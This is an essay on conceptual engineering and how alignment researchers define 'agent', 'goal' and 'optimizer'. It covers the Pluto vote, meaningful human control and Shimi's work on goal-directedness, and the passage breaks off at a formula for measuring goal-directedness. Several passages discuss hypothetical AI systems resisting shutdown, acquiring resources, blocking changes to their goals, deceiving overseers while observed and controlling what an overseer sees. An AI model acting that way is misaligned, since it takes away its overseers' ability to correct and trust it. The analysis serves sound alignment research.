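# Designing the Concepts of Agent, Goal and Optimizer for AI Alignment

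## What it means to design a concept

Conceptual engineering is a philosophical method for assessing and improving concepts. Someone who uses it asks which concept people should have for a given purpose, and treats the inherited concept as only one candidate. The literature under that name has grown quickly since 2018, when the philosopher Herman Cappelen published *Fixing Language*, but the practice is older. *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (de Donato-Rodríguez, 2025) links it to Rudolf Carnap's "explication", in which a theorist replaces a loose everyday concept with a more exact one. The method is relevant to artificial intelligence because many arguments that AI systems could become dangerous depend on the words "agent", "goal" and "optimizer", which have no generally accepted definitions.

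### Analysis, realism and engineering

Suppose a philosopher argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023) use this case in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* to ask what such a philosopher is doing, and find three answers in the literature.

Conceptual analysts think philosophers describe concepts that we already have, so they test claims about a concept against how competent speakers judge cases. For example, if someone claims that an attack that shuts down a power grid for a week and kills nobody is an act of war, but most speakers refuse to call it one, that is strong evidence against the claim.

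A realist takes the claim to be about war itself, whatever speakers think. People can be wrong about what belongs to a kind, and research can correct them. The word "fish" perhaps covered whales in the seventeenth century, and the philosopher Sarah Sawyer, whose work Koch and colleagues review, regards the later exclusion of whales as a scientific discovery. On this reading, someone who studies wars closely enough might discover that cyberattacks are wars.

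A conceptual engineer treats a definition of war as a proposal about which concept to have, even if it departs from the present concept and fails to capture what war really is. The evidence for or against the definition therefore depends on what the concept is for. If the concept is meant to mark when a state may respond with force, a broad definition would permit missile strikes in response to damage confined to a computer network, which is a reason against it. A historian who wants to group similar conflicts would weigh other things. Speakers' objections to the power-grid case would refute the analyst's definition, but to the engineer they show only that the new concept would take some getting used to.

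Conceptual engineers care about "the concepts we ought to have", as Jennifer Nado puts it (quoted by de Donato-Rodríguez). In *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022) argue that philosophers of technology regularly propose new concepts without realising it, and that they would handle questions of method better if they did realise it.

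### The redefinition of "planet"

Cappelen's examples of conceptual engineering include the vote that removed Pluto from the list of planets. The word "planet" comes from the Greek for "wanderer", and for most of history it meant a bright point that moved against the stars. Nobody needed a definition while the list stayed short. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, and textbooks listed nine planets for decades afterwards. According to Cooper's *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (2026), doubts began in the 1990s, when astronomers found other distant bodies with orbits like Pluto's. Then in 2005 a team found Eris, which is slightly smaller than Pluto across but about 25 per cent more massive (National Geographic, *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago*, 2026). If Pluto was a planet, Eris had a good claim to be one too, and it was unclear how long the list would grow.

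The decision fell to the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the largest professional body for astronomers. On 16 August 2006 the IAU (2006) published a draft definition that would have given the solar system twelve planets: eight "classical" ones, Ceres, and three "plutons", with Pluto as the model for that last group. Eight days later, at their general assembly in Prague, the members adopted something quite different. Under the resolution that the IAU (2006) released that day, a body has to meet three conditions to count as a planet:

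- (a) it orbits the Sun,
- (b) it is massive enough for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
- (c) it has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets (a) and (b) but fails (c). The definition passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. The resolution that made Pluto a "dwarf planet" and the prototype of a new category of bodies beyond Neptune passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. A proposal to call that category "plutonian objects" failed by three votes.

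Astronomers could not have used measurements to choose between the definition that gave twelve planets and the one that gave eight, since both fitted everything they knew about Pluto. Once the members of the International Astronomical Union had agreed that a planet must have cleared its orbit, astronomers could use observations to determine whether a given body had done so.

The definition has a mixed record as a tool. It stopped the list of planets from growing with each new find in the outer solar system. But condition (a) requires a planet to orbit the Sun, which leaves out the roughly 6,000 worlds astronomers have found around other stars. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for those in 2018, with an upper limit of 13 times the mass of Jupiter. Condition (c) is vague. Ravi Kumar Kopparapu, a planetary scientist at NASA, told National Geographic that not even Earth or Jupiter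 has cleared its orbit, because asteroids share the paths of both.

Some planetary scientists reject the definition. *Moons Are Planets* (2021) argues that researchers in the field have kept using a geological and geophysical concept of a planet despite the vote, that this concept includes moons, and that it gives more scientific insight than the IAU's. It would also make the list of planets much longer. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a congressional hearing in 2026 that Pluto should be a planet again, and *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't* (Pearson, 2026) reports that consistency might then require more than 100 new planets, including our own Moon. Paul Byrne, a planetary scientist who would count Pluto and the other dwarf planets, acknowledged to Cooper that "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto." Both camps want a concept that is useful to science, but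 they differ over what it should be used for. A geologist interested in mountains and glaciers may well need a different concept from an astronomer interested in orbits.

### Haslanger's question

In *Gender and Race* (2000), the philosopher Sally Haslanger describes the general issue behind such disputes. Someone who asks "What is knowledge?" may want an account of our concept of knowledge, which calls for reflection. They may want to know what kind of thing, if any, our talk of knowledge picks out, which calls for looking at the world. Or they may be asking what the point of having the concept is, and which concept would best serve that purpose. Haslanger first called this last kind of project "analytical" and later "ameliorative", which is now the usual name.

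Haslanger argues that the point of a concept can't just be to let us state truths, because truths are too easy to come by. Anyone can list thousands of truths about the objects in a room without producing a theory, since a theory selects the truths that bear on some question. For example, "Pluto is not a planet" is true in the IAU's sense of the word and "Pluto is a planet" is true in the geophysical sense, so truth alone cannot decide which sense to adopt. Haslanger proposes deciding by the purpose of the inquiry.

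Haslanger's purpose was to fight injustice, and in particular to identify and explain lasting inequalities between males and females and between people of different colours. Eklund's *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy* gives Haslanger's definition of "woman", on which someone is a woman if and only if (i) others systematically subordinate that person along some dimension, such as the economic, legal or social, and (ii) they single the person out for this treatment by bodily features, real or imagined, that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Few speakers would say this is what they mean by the word, and Haslanger does not claim that it is. She also allows that people with other concerns may need other definitions.

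One objection to the method is that it changes the subject. Someone who asks what a woman is may feel that an answer about subordination doesn't address their question. Haslanger replies that ordinary concepts are vague enough to be stretched or shrunk, within limits. She holds that a new meaning for an old word is warranted on semantic grounds if the word's central functions stay the same, for example if it still helps to organise or explain the core phenomena that people used it to describe. She adds a political condition, which she finds much harder to state in general terms.

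A definition that suits one purpose can fail another. Katharine Jenkins and other critics objected that Haslanger's definition of "woman" seems to exclude trans women. Eklund thinks the complaint concerns the label more than the concept, because a made-up word for the same concept would not have raised the same difficulty.

### The function of a concept

The function of a concept is the job it does, or should do, for the people who use it. Van de Poel (2025) points out in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* that functions range from very general ones, such as representing things or reasoning about causes, to narrow ones, such as managing the risks of a new technology. A single word may have several functions. Control engineers use "control" to separate systems they can steer from those they cannot, and to keep a system's outputs within acceptable bounds. Political theorists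 use it to evaluate democratic institutions. A definition that works well for thermostats will not help anyone decide whether voters control their parliament, but this is not a flaw in the definition.

A concept's function is sometimes plain from the way people use the word. In other cases, a philosopher has to reconstruct it from the concept's history, or an engineer wants the concept to do something that no concept has yet done. Philosophers disagree about whether a general theory of concept functions is possible or even needed, and some settle for asking what matters in the inquiry at hand. Either way, critics can use the function as a standard and fault a concept for serving its function badly or for having a function that isn't worth serving.

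A conceptual engineer who finds a fault in a concept has several options. *Revising* the concept means changing what it covers or the rules for its use, as the IAU did with "planet". *Adding* a concept means introducing one that had no earlier counterpart, as the same vote did with "dwarf planet". *Replacing* a concept means putting one or more different concepts in its place. The philosopher Kevin Scharp argues that our concept of truth is inconsistent because of paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", and proposes that theorists use a pair of new concepts instead, while leaving everyday talk of truth alone. *Abandoning* a concept means dropping it without replacing it, which may be the right course where using it at all presupposes something false, as some philosophers think is the case with racial slurs. Cappelen and David Plunkett, in their introduction to *Conceptual Engineering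 and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020), also mention the option of living with the defect.

Revising a concept and replacing it are not sharply distinct. Whether "planet" after 2006 expresses a revised version of the old concept or a new concept under the old name depends on how strictly one counts concepts, and Eklund doubts that the answer matters much. Two questions are more serious: whether anyone can deliberately change what a word means in public use, and why others should accept a conceptual engineer's proposal, which philosophers call the authority problem.

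### A procedure, and "control" in self-driving cars

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, distils a common procedure from published case studies. It consists of four questions:

1. What is the current, dominant conception of the concept?
2. What job does the concept do, or what job do we want it to do?
3. Where does it fail at that job?
4. What new conception would do the job better?

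A conception here is one way of making a concept precise. The case studies usually stop at the fourth question. Van de Poel suggests adding a trial in which people use the new conception, see whether it works better, and adjust it.

Van de Poel's worked example is "control" in self-driving cars, with definitions from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. The current conception is *operational control*, which a person has over an outcome if and only if they can, or at some time could, causally influence it. Veluwenkamp and colleagues describe a similar conception among engineers, in which anyone physically able to intervene in a system's operation has operational control over the system.

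Veluwenkamp wants the concept to lower the risk we impose on other people and to let us hold the right people responsible when something goes wrong.

Once a car does most of the driving, the concept of operational control helps little with preventing crashes or assigning responsibility for them. A passenger reading a newspaper behind the wheel has operational control because they could grab the wheel at any moment, but this protects nobody if the crash happens before they can look up and understand the situation. The condition is also very easy to satisfy. The passenger, the programmer who tuned the brakes and the pedestrian who steps off the kerb can all causally influence whether a collision happens, so an investigator who asks which of them had control learns little about whom to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether such cars create "responsibility gaps", in which harm occurs and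 nobody is properly answerable for it. Veluwenkamp and colleagues add that even without such gaps, it is unclear how responsibility should be divided, and they point to the different ways Google and Uber reacted to a crash.

The proposed replacement is *meaningful human control*. A person has meaningful human control over a system if and only if (1) the system tracks that person's reasons and (2) its design ensures that the tracing condition applies to that person. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* explains both conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Tracing requires a design that lets people follow the outcome of anything the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

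Operational control relates a person to an outcome, whereas meaningful human control relates a person to a system. Meaningful human control no longer requires the ability to seize the wheel, so a car with no steering wheel could qualify, provided that it brakes for the reasons its designers would want it to brake and that an investigator can trace each journey back to someone. Roughly, the tracking condition is meant to lower risk and the tracing condition is meant to place responsibility. The new concept is harder to apply, because two careful engineers might disagree about whether a car responds to the relevant moral reasons, whereas anyone can check whether a passenger can reach the brake.

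Manufacturers could test the new definition by building cars to it, then checking whether fewer people get hurt and whether investigators agree more often about who should answer for an accident. Guido Löhr and Veluwenkamp include a similar step in their work on whether a care robot can be a "colleague", which de Donato-Rodríguez summarises. They first study who uses the word and what those people value, then turn the values into requirements for the concept, and finally ask the same people whether the result satisfies them.

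### The vague words in arguments about AI

The procedure begins with the conception in current use, and the current conceptions of the words that matter most in discussions of AI risk are loose. An agent is, roughly, something that acts on its surroundings to bring about results. A goal is an outcome that an agent works towards. An optimizer is a system that searches for, or steers towards, states that rank high by some standard. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue.

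Under a broad enough definition, a thermostat is an agent whose goal is to keep a room at twenty degrees. This is harmless unless people draw conclusions from the words. Suppose someone argues that anything with a goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot reach its goal when it is off, and that the AI agents companies now sell will therefore resist shutdown because they have goals. This argument works only if "goal" means the same thing in both premises. The claim about shutdown is plausible for systems that model the future and plan ahead, but these products may have goals only in a broad sense that also applies to a thermostat.

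Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by concluding that a program poses no danger because it has no goals in the full human sense. They are right that it lacks such goals, but the danger might require something much less.

Specialists also use the same word to mean different things. Van de Poel remarks that computer scientists discussing the agency of an artificial agent mean something quite different from moral philosophers discussing human agency. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler distinguishes two senses of "autonomous". The strong sense describes an imagined superintelligence that generates its own goals and interests, which might diverge radically from ours. The milder sense describes any system to which we hand over significant control within some domain, and self-driving cars already fit. Wheeler suggests that the milder kind may be the more pressing concern. Worries about the two kinds call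 for different evidence.

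## What alignment research needs the concepts to do

Alignment researchers who want better definitions of "agent" and "goal" have to say what job each concept should do, which is the second question in van de Poel's procedure. *Why do we care about agency for alignment*, a question posted on an alignment forum, notes that many people think agency is crucial but that there seems to be no canonical list of reasons. The poster wanted reasons tied to a situation. They considered "We want to know whether this AI is a dangerous agent" too vague, and thought it better to say that we have a system whose goals may differ from ours, that we fear it may seek power if they do, and that we want to examine its internal workings to find out how worried to be.

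Alignment researchers had run into the same difficulty in an earlier debate about goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour or workings serve to bring about some outcome. During that debate, they came across the term "conceptual engineering".

### The forward and backward approaches

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described what he called the Misspecified Goal argument. It holds, roughly, that very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against us. Shah read this as a worry about long-term goal-directed behaviour, but he admitted that he had no clear way to distinguish it from other behaviour.

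Adam Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020) argued that a clearer concept of goal-directedness would help several existing lines of alignment research. Shimi described this work as deconfusion, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's name for research meant to let people think about a topic without constantly making mistakes.

Shimi saw two ways to define goal-directedness. The *forward* approach is to start from intuitions about which systems pursue goals, turn them into a definition, and apply it to arguments about AI risk. The *backward* approach is to start from the risk arguments and work out which property of a system they rely on. Shimi expected the two to meet in the middle, but he gradually lost interest in the backward approach and dropped it.

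His reason came from trying it on *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper in which Steve Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves, become more rational, protect themselves and acquire resources. Shimi asked which feature of goal-directedness each argument uses. The self-improvement argument relies on a goal-directed system doing things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. The rationality argument relies on much the same thing and, as far as Shimi could tell, so does every other risk argument that mentions goals. But this is just the ordinary idea of pursuing a goal, which he was already trying to define, so studying the arguments didn't help him define it.

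Shimi therefore proposed that researchers first propose a definition, then test it against philosophical intuitions, and only then test it against the risk arguments. He accepted that some other concept, unrelated to goals, might connect the risk arguments, but he was betting on this one.

### Conceptual engineering enters the debate

One commenter doubted that the two approaches were distinct. If the forward approach uses only intuitions about humans, it will probably miss important ideas. If it also uses intuitions about extreme cases such as superintelligences, it already starts from the systems that the risk arguments are about.

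The commenter also thought that Shimi was looking for a fundamental property that does not exist. Nobody has a formal definition of a table or of democracy, and philosophers have failed for centuries to find one for knowledge. It is often better to treat a complex concept as a loose cluster of traits, ask which are most useful to include, and then study each trait in the same way. They added that academic philosophers were moving in this direction under the name "conceptual engineering". The link probably led to *Conceptual Engineering*, a forum post that goes through a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers and criticises the belief that concepts have necessary and sufficient conditions.

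The commenter's own plan had four steps:

1. Accept that people could build AI systems that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
2. Identify the kinds of thinking that such systems share, such as making long-term plans.
3. Among these, find the traits that add a lot to the danger and little to the system's usefulness.
4. Design training so that those traits do not arise.

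This plan uses a definition to choose what to train against. The traits found at step 3 need not amount to what people ordinarily call agency, as long as removing them makes systems safer.

Shimi admitted that his distinction between forward and backward was getting shakier, and he thought the field was still stuck at step 3. But he kept looking for a central idea, and pointed to Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who has written books on knowledge and causation. According to the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, Halpern works through the traditional puzzles, formalises a core idea, and then adjusts it to suit a particular problem, even if the result looks odd beside ordinary language.

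Shimi wanted to treat goal-directedness in the same way. He thought there was probably a core concept, close to the goal-directedness of humans, that can take different forms for different uses, including alignment. He thought finding the core first and then fitting it to alignment would be more efficient than aiming for the alignment form directly. The core might be, for instance, that a system keeps reaching the same outcome when its circumstances change. A researcher worried about shutdown could then add that the system must foresee obstacles, which would exclude a thermostat. Shimi's compromise saves effort if several uses share a core, but otherwise the search for one delays work on the concept alignment needs.

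Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, had argued for something close to the backward approach from the start. He wanted a definition that makes the AI risk arguments work, and he worried that testing definitions against philosophical intuitions might rule out one that does. Suppose a definition excludes people who make tea out of habit, whom most of us would say have a goal, but correctly identifies the systems that would resist shutdown. Under Shimi's order of work, it might fail the test against intuitions and never be tested against the risk arguments. Kokotajlo thought that intuitions should guide the search for definitions, but that conflicting with them should not be enough to reject a definition. Shimi agreed that a definition could discard some intuitions if it served the risk arguments, though he still expected most intuitions to be a good guide. Kokotajlo's criterion could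 be called circular, because a concept made to fit an argument may not be good evidence for it.

Shimi later changed his mind about where to begin. "I was wrong", he wrote in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, and he thanked John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, for pushing him to start from applications. Shimi had been arguing that deconfusion should always start from applications, but had made an exception for goal-directedness. He thought this had slowed him down because he had followed tangents with no way to check whether they were relevant, and had overlooked research directions that even a quick look at the applications would have suggested.

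### Convergent subgoals

Shimi's list of applications begins with convergent subgoals, which are aims such as self-preservation and gaining resources that help with almost any final goal. Suppose an AI system's goal is to translate every book in a library. If its operators switch it off, the remaining books stay untranslated, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has reasons to acquire more computers, which would speed up the work, and to prevent anyone from changing its goal. The same reasoning applies to a system that designs bridges or trades shares.

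The reasoning holds only for a system that represents that someone might switch it off and chooses its actions by their effect on its goal, so it does not apply to a thermostat. It also fails for some goals, since a system whose only goal is to be off by noon has no reason to keep running after noon.

Shimi notes that without convergent subgoals, even a very capable system would let people shut it down, which would greatly reduce the risk from a badly chosen goal. He concludes that high goal-directedness should be a necessary condition for having convergent subgoals, but need not be a sufficient one. A system with low goal-directedness should not have them, but a highly goal-directed system may lack them too. For example, a system whose goal is to be off by noon has no subgoal of surviving.

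Shimi suggests three ways to use this constraint. Researchers can look for simpler conditions that each subgoal requires, in the hope that these are components of goal-directedness. A system's representation of its own shutdown is one candidate. They can also compare systems that have a given subgoal with systems that lack it, or start from Alex Turner's theorems about when systems seek power and ask what a system must be like for the theorems to apply.

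Some researchers doubt that the usual account of these subgoals fits real systems. *Contra strong coherence*, by the forum member Dragon God, argues that animals and machine-learning systems run patterns of thought that worked well in the past, each active only in some contexts, rather than choosing whichever action scores highest on one simple, fixed goal. Dragon God accepts that such systems might still show convergent subgoals, but perhaps in very different ways from those the original arguments predicted.

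Critics replied that a system with shifting values could still build another system that maximises a fixed goal, or could make its own values more consistent to get more of what it wants. Dragon God answered that nobody has shown why it would want to, and that people don't know how to build sophisticated maximisers by design. The successor argument is harder to dismiss than the other, since it doesn't require the first system to change. If Dragon God is right, the necessary condition may still hold, but researchers should expect both self-protection and goal-directedness to come in degrees. A system that protects itself only in some contexts might be goal-directed only in those contexts.

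### Optimal policies, inner alignment and approval

Alignment research also needs these concepts to replace optimal policies as a model of AI systems with goals. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, and an optimal policy achieves the goal at least as well as any other. Researchers often use this model because a known goal then tightly constrains the behaviour and makes the long-run result easy to predict. But nobody has built an optimal policy for a complicated real task. Shimi's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which is extremely good but not strictly optimal.

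This matters because, Shimi thinks, optimal systems usually behave differently from merely competent ones. The best strategy often depends on subtle tricks that only an exhaustive search would find. The same difference is why researchers hope that quantilizers, proposed systems that choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one, would cause fewer catastrophes. Researchers who study only optimal policies might waste time on problems that never occur in practice, or look too late for problems that appear long before systems are optimal.

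Shimi wants to replace the assumption of optimality with goal-directedness plus some assumption about competence. He says this gives no simple necessary condition but does yield several requirements. The concept has to cover the competent systems that people build. It also has to exclude some policies, because a category that contains everything is useless. Finally, it should separate trying from succeeding. An average chess player loses many games but is still trying to win, so a definition based only on results would miss what the average player and the champion have in common.

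Inner alignment constrains the definition of goal-directedness in the opposite direction than convergent subgoals do. Inner alignment is the match between the objective people use to train a model and the objective, if any, that the trained model pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimisation* introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that runs its own optimization process with its own objective. Shimi says the concept has constantly confused people, and he fears it is too narrow, since some trained models might pursue goals without any internal search or explicit representation of the goal. He therefore wants goal-directedness to be a *sufficient* condition for the paper's arguments to apply, meaning that any system that counts as goal-directed should face the problems the paper describes.

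He adds that every mesa-optimizer should count as goal-directed. He would also like the new concept to be less confusing than the one it replaces. He expects it to be easier to define, though he suspects he is biased about this.

Shimi's last application is to approval-directed systems, which aim to do what a human overseer would approve of. Shah and Paul Christiano, who proposed the design, have both suggested that such systems are less goal-directed than pure maximizers, which push some quantity as high as they can. The goal of an approval-directed system seems more flexible, and the system might not have the same convergent subgoals. A definition of goal-directedness should therefore place approval-directed systems near the bottom of the scale, or at least below pure maximizers.

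This is the weakest of the four constraints, because Shimi shares the intuition but says he has not found a convincing way to articulate it. Combining it with the first application is also risky, because a definition cannot settle how a machine will behave. If low goal-directedness rules out convergent subgoals, and approval-directed systems have low goal-directedness by definition, it follows that they cannot seek power. Yet an approval-directed system might learn that it gets more approval by controlling what the overseer sees, and a researcher who found this would have to give up either the ranking or the necessary condition.

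### Whether one concept can meet all the constraints

Three of the constraints limit the extension of "goal-directed", the set of things it applies to. To simplify, treat goal-directedness as a yes-or-no matter, although Shimi expects it to come in degrees. Let *G* be the set of goal-directed systems, *C* the systems with convergent subgoals, *M* the mesa-optimizers, and *R* the systems to which the arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimisation* apply. Then Shimi wants:

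- *C* ⊆ *G* (everything with convergent subgoals is goal-directed)
- *M* ⊆ *G* (every mesa-optimizer is goal-directed)
- *G* ⊆ *R* (the paper's arguments apply to everything goal-directed)

The first and third together imply *C* ⊆ *R*, so every system with convergent subgoals would face the problems described in the paper. That seems false. Suppose a programmer hand-codes a planner that searches for the schedule that delivers the most parcels. If the planner can foresee being switched off, it may have a reason to prevent that, which puts the planner in *C*. But the paper's central worry is that training may produce a model with the wrong objective, and nobody trained this planner. Its objective is exactly what the programmer wrote, so it is outside *R*.

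No definition of "goal-directed" can satisfy both constraints for this planner. One solution is to apply the constraints only to trained models, which Shimi probably had in mind. Another is to use one concept for predicting convergent subgoals and a second for the problems of training.

### Kosoy's reasons for starting from goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has defended the focus on goals. According to SJ Beard, who warns against assuming that advanced AI must become a goal-directed maximiser, Kosoy argues that people want AI systems to achieve goals for them, that they worry about systems with bad goals, and that stopping such systems is also a goal.

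Beard agrees with most of this but argues that, although we should worry about systems with bad goals, the worry does not tell us what future systems will be like. Beard recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard told Manhattan Project workers who had grown complacent to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice was useful even though uranium has no desires, and Beard says that thinking of uranium this way neither affected it nor distorted the science. But if people describe AI systems as goal-directed in texts that later become training data, or choose training methods on that assumption, they may help make the systems goal-directed.

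Beard responds to Kosoy's other reasons by asking whether directing systems towards goals is the only option. We often guide people and institutions by other means, such as vague mission statements, checks and balances, and social norms. According to Beard, Kosoy then asks what the alternative would be. Beard admits to not having one yet and calls this a clear weakness.

Another participant gave an economic reason for taking goals seriously. An AI that could run a company on its own would be worth a lot of money, so someone will probably try to build one whatever safety researchers prefer. A safe approach therefore has to compete with such systems or prevent them. Beard replied that market incentives are only part of what motivates people, who also care about their status and reputation, and most of whom have some concern for others.

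The economic argument gives researchers a good reason to have a concept of goal-directedness, even if some useful AI systems turn out not to be goal-directed. But it does not show that any particular system is goal-directed. That depends on the definition and on evidence about the system.

### Five jobs for a definition

Shimi's applications, the answers to the question about agency and the work on "control" in self-driving cars suggest five jobs for definitions of "agent", "goal" and "optimizer":

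1. Explain why a system would be dangerous.
2. Predict what a system will do in new conditions.
3. Sort systems by how much scrutiny they need.
4. Give designers something to aim for or avoid.
5. Help to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

Kokotajlo's criterion concerns explanation. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sets out an "agentic threat model", in which transformative AI will be agentic and such agentic systems will seek power. It asks what makes a system an agent, what about agency might lead to power-seeking, and whether we should expect transformative AI to be that kind of agent. As with the shutdown argument in the previous section, "agent" must keep one meaning at every step. If the definition is so broad that almost any software qualifies, the answer to the last question is an easy yes, but the link to power-seeking is likely to be much harder to defend.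 The post adds that agency and power-seeking both come in degrees, so a good explanation should include how much agency leads to how much power-seeking.

An engineer may want to predict what an existing system will do next, given what it has done so far, or to predict, before running a training method, what sort of system it will produce. One person who discussed this with Shimi stressed training, partly because a system might behave well under observation to deceive its overseers, and partly because anyone who finds a dangerous goal will need to know how it arose to avoid producing it again. Shimi preferred to start with a property that researchers could check in a finished system.

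The question about agency came with a scale that might help with both prediction and scrutiny. A system at the low end follows only very broad heuristics that it learned in training, while one at the high end reasons its way to strategies unlike anything it has seen. A system's position on the scale gives some idea of which precautions to take, such as how far to trust an off switch, and interpretability tools might one day show that position. But a system with excellent heuristics and very little agency could also be dangerous, so inspectors should not use this scale alone.

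Designers may want to avoid agency by building tools that only answer questions. They would still need a definition of "agent", because they might build one by accident. Other designers want their system to have a particular property. *We are confused about agency* observes that established research agendas mostly work on one confusion about agency that seems relevant to safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably allow another to correct it. A designer who wants a system to reliably allow correction needs to know what counts as correction, which a definition of "agent" might not cover.

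Shimi's applications do not include responsibility, but the case of "control" shows why they should. Suppose an AI travel agent spends a customer's savings on the wrong flights. The customer wants to know who set it up, who could have stopped it and who should pay. Whether the program has convergent subgoals is irrelevant to these questions. A definition that treats the program as the author of the purchase might even give the company that deployed it an excuse.

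The same definition can do one of these jobs well and another badly. In answer to the question about agency, one contributor defended defining an agent as anything that people can usefully model as having goals, and applied this definition to the chess program Stockfish. If you model Stockfish as trying to win, you can predict that it will beat you, even though you cannot predict its moves. The definition therefore works very well for forecasting the result of a game.

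Suppose a safety inspector has a hundred systems to check and enough time to study ten. Under this definition, Stockfish is clearly an agent and goes near the top of the list. But Stockfish only considers moves on a chessboard. It has no representation of its operators or the computer it runs on, so it can't plan to avoid being switched off. The inspector would do better with a definition that also requires a system to model the world in which people might interfere with it. That definition would take Stockfish off the list, but it wouldn't help someone predict who will win a chess game.

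The inspector also needs a definition that other inspectors will apply in the same way. Whether it is useful to model something as having goals can depend on what the observer knows. Someone who understands little about computers may find it easiest to think of a laptop as wanting things, while an engineer has better ways to predict what it will do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind attempts to formalise the goals of AI systems and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This is a more serious problem for a regulator, who has to justify inspecting one company's system and not another's, than for someone who only wants to predict a laptop and can use whichever model works.

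*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* looks for a test for goals that depends less on the observer. It argues that systems that robustly pursue preferred states in many contexts can become hard to predict, intervene on and govern. It proposes intervening on a system to distinguish apparent goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. An inspector might, for example, disturb a delivery robot's route and see whether it finds another way to the same address. Two inspectors could agree on the result, though they would still have to decide which disturbances to try and how much recovery counts as having a goal.

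## Designing a definition of "goal"

An inspector who disturbs a delivery robot's route still needs a definition of "goal" to interpret what the robot does next. This section compares three proposals. Under the *interpretive definition*, a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it predicts its behaviour well. The *prediction score*, from 2024, measures how well ascribing a goal to a system predicts its behaviour. The *effort score*, from 2025, measures how fully a language model uses its abilities to pursue a goal someone has given it.

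The five jobs above are the main standard for judging them, and common intuitions about goals are a weaker one, as Kokotajlo recommended. Five intuitions recur in writing about goals:

- Not everything counts as a goal. "Do exactly what I am about to do" should not.
- Knowing a system's goal helps people explain and predict its behaviour, and does so better than a mechanical description.
- A system with a goal adapts when its surroundings change. Psychologists use this to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit.
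- A more goal-directed system looks further ahead. Alignment researchers stress this, while philosophers and psychologists mostly do not.
- Having a goal takes only a little ability, but a more goal-directed system moves towards its goal more efficiently.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, you work out how its parts move under the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume that it does what its designer or evolution shaped it to do. From the *intentional stance*, you attribute beliefs and desires to it and expect it to do what would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Someone who predicts that Stockfish will win because it is trying to win is using the intentional stance.

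The interpretive definition makes successful prediction the test of whether a system has a goal at all. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes this view, which philosophers call interpretationism. A system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, as it does for people but not for apples. Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist may also attribute these states to language models, because the hypothesis explains how a model can coin a new name and use it to refer to something.

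The word "well" needs a standard of comparison. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and for any behaviour there is a utility function that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. As Rohin Shah pointed out, anything can therefore be described as pursuing a goal. Dennett's answer is to adopt the intentional stance only when it improves predictions, but he does not say how to weigh accuracy against effort. People also adopt the stance too readily. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that picked out keywords and turned them into questions, quickly became attached to it, though a page of rules would have predicted its replies better than any theory of its desires.

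Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail when conditions change. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes Portia spiders, which take long detours to reach their prey and seem to plan the route first. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Someone who assumed the spider had a plan would predict its route well in ordinary terrain, but not where the lines led away from the prey.

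Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that a system acts on an internal model of the world and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions where it was trained. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two internal models that match everything an observer could record in training. If another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level, one model predicts that the first treatment succeeds with probability 0.2 and the second with 0.8, while the other model predicts 0.8 and 0.4. An observer who knows exactly what the AI is trying to maximise therefore still cannot tell which treatment it will choose. In other cases an observer can rule out some actions, and the paper gives the exact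 condition for this.

### A score for how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Given a utility function *U*, MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues *U* than by guessing at random.

The tester first needs to know what a system pursuing *U* would do. Assuming perfect play would exclude clumsy systems, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a system could reach. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Call this family of policies *Q*. The score for a system with policy π is then

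MEG(π, *U*) = max over *q* in *Q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *d* is the action the system takes in situation *s*, *n* is the number of actions open to it, the sum runs over its decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

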